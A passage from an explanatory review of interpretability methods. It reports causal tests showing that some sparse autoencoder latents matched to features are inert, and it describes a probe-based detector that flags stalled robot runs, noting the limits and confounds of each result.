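Researchers can run the same tests on a latent that seems to match a feature. In the audit that also examined overlap between features, Bal tested two sparse autoencoders, one good and one deliberately poor, trained on the earlier toy network that represented 22 of its 32 features well. For each feature, Bal found the latent with the most similar decoder vector, ran 500 inputs containing only that feature, and counted the latent as causally inert if it never activated. Bal also measured the network's output after setting each latent to zero and after forcing it to a fixed value when the feature was absent.

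In the first run, 17 of the 22 matched latents in the poor autoencoder were inert, compared with 2 of 22 in the good one. The paper's abstract describes the 17 as 77% of features that passed a standard test, a cosine of at least 0.90. But some of the 22 matches fell below that cut-off, and the paper names only one of the 17 as passing. When Bal retrained both autoencoders, 3 of 18 latents were inert in the poor one and 2 of 22 in the good one, among the matches that passed. In GPT-2 small, 7 of 83 concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those 7 latents was inert.

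Each of the two inert matches in the good autoencoder involved a pair of features pointing in opposite directions. The autoencoder had one latent for each pair, which activated for one feature and never for the other. Setting the latent to zero therefore had no effect on the second feature. But forcing it to a negative value raised the second feature's output by over 200 times the average change in the other outputs. So a latent that can't detect a feature can still steer it, though only with values that its encoder never produces.

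An inert latent is a fault in the autoencoder's description of the network, and the network may still use the feature. Bal's test presented features one at a time, so it can't show how latents behave when several features occur together. The toy results come from only two autoencoders in each run, and the GPT-2 result comes from a single layer.

### Probes as detectors

A probe can be a good detector without reading something the model uses, as long as the relationship between its output and the feature holds on the inputs it will be used on. Shi and colleagues put a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature, but detection doesn't need a stronger claim.

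Bhardwaj and colleagues turned their progress probe into a detector even though steering with it had failed. The detector compares the probe's estimate of the time remaining with the time a normal run would have left, and raises an alarm if the robot falls too far behind. They tested it on runs with camera images spoiled by noise, blur, altered colours or black patches. It separated these runs from normal ones with an AUC of 0.96, without training on any spoiled images. A detector trained on labelled runs scored 0.89 on kinds of damage it hadn't seen. On unfamiliar tasks, the detector trained on labelled runs did better, scoring 0.92 compared with 0.85 for the probe-based one.

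Elapsed time may account for some of the probe's success. Failed runs probably last longer, and the alarm signal rises over time even if the probe's output stays constant. The comparison didn't include a detector that used elapsed time alone.

Causal tests can still show what a detector will miss. This detector uses the layer-0 probe, whose output barely changed when the instruction changed. It can detect a stalled robot, but probably not one that is smoothly picking up the wrong fruit.
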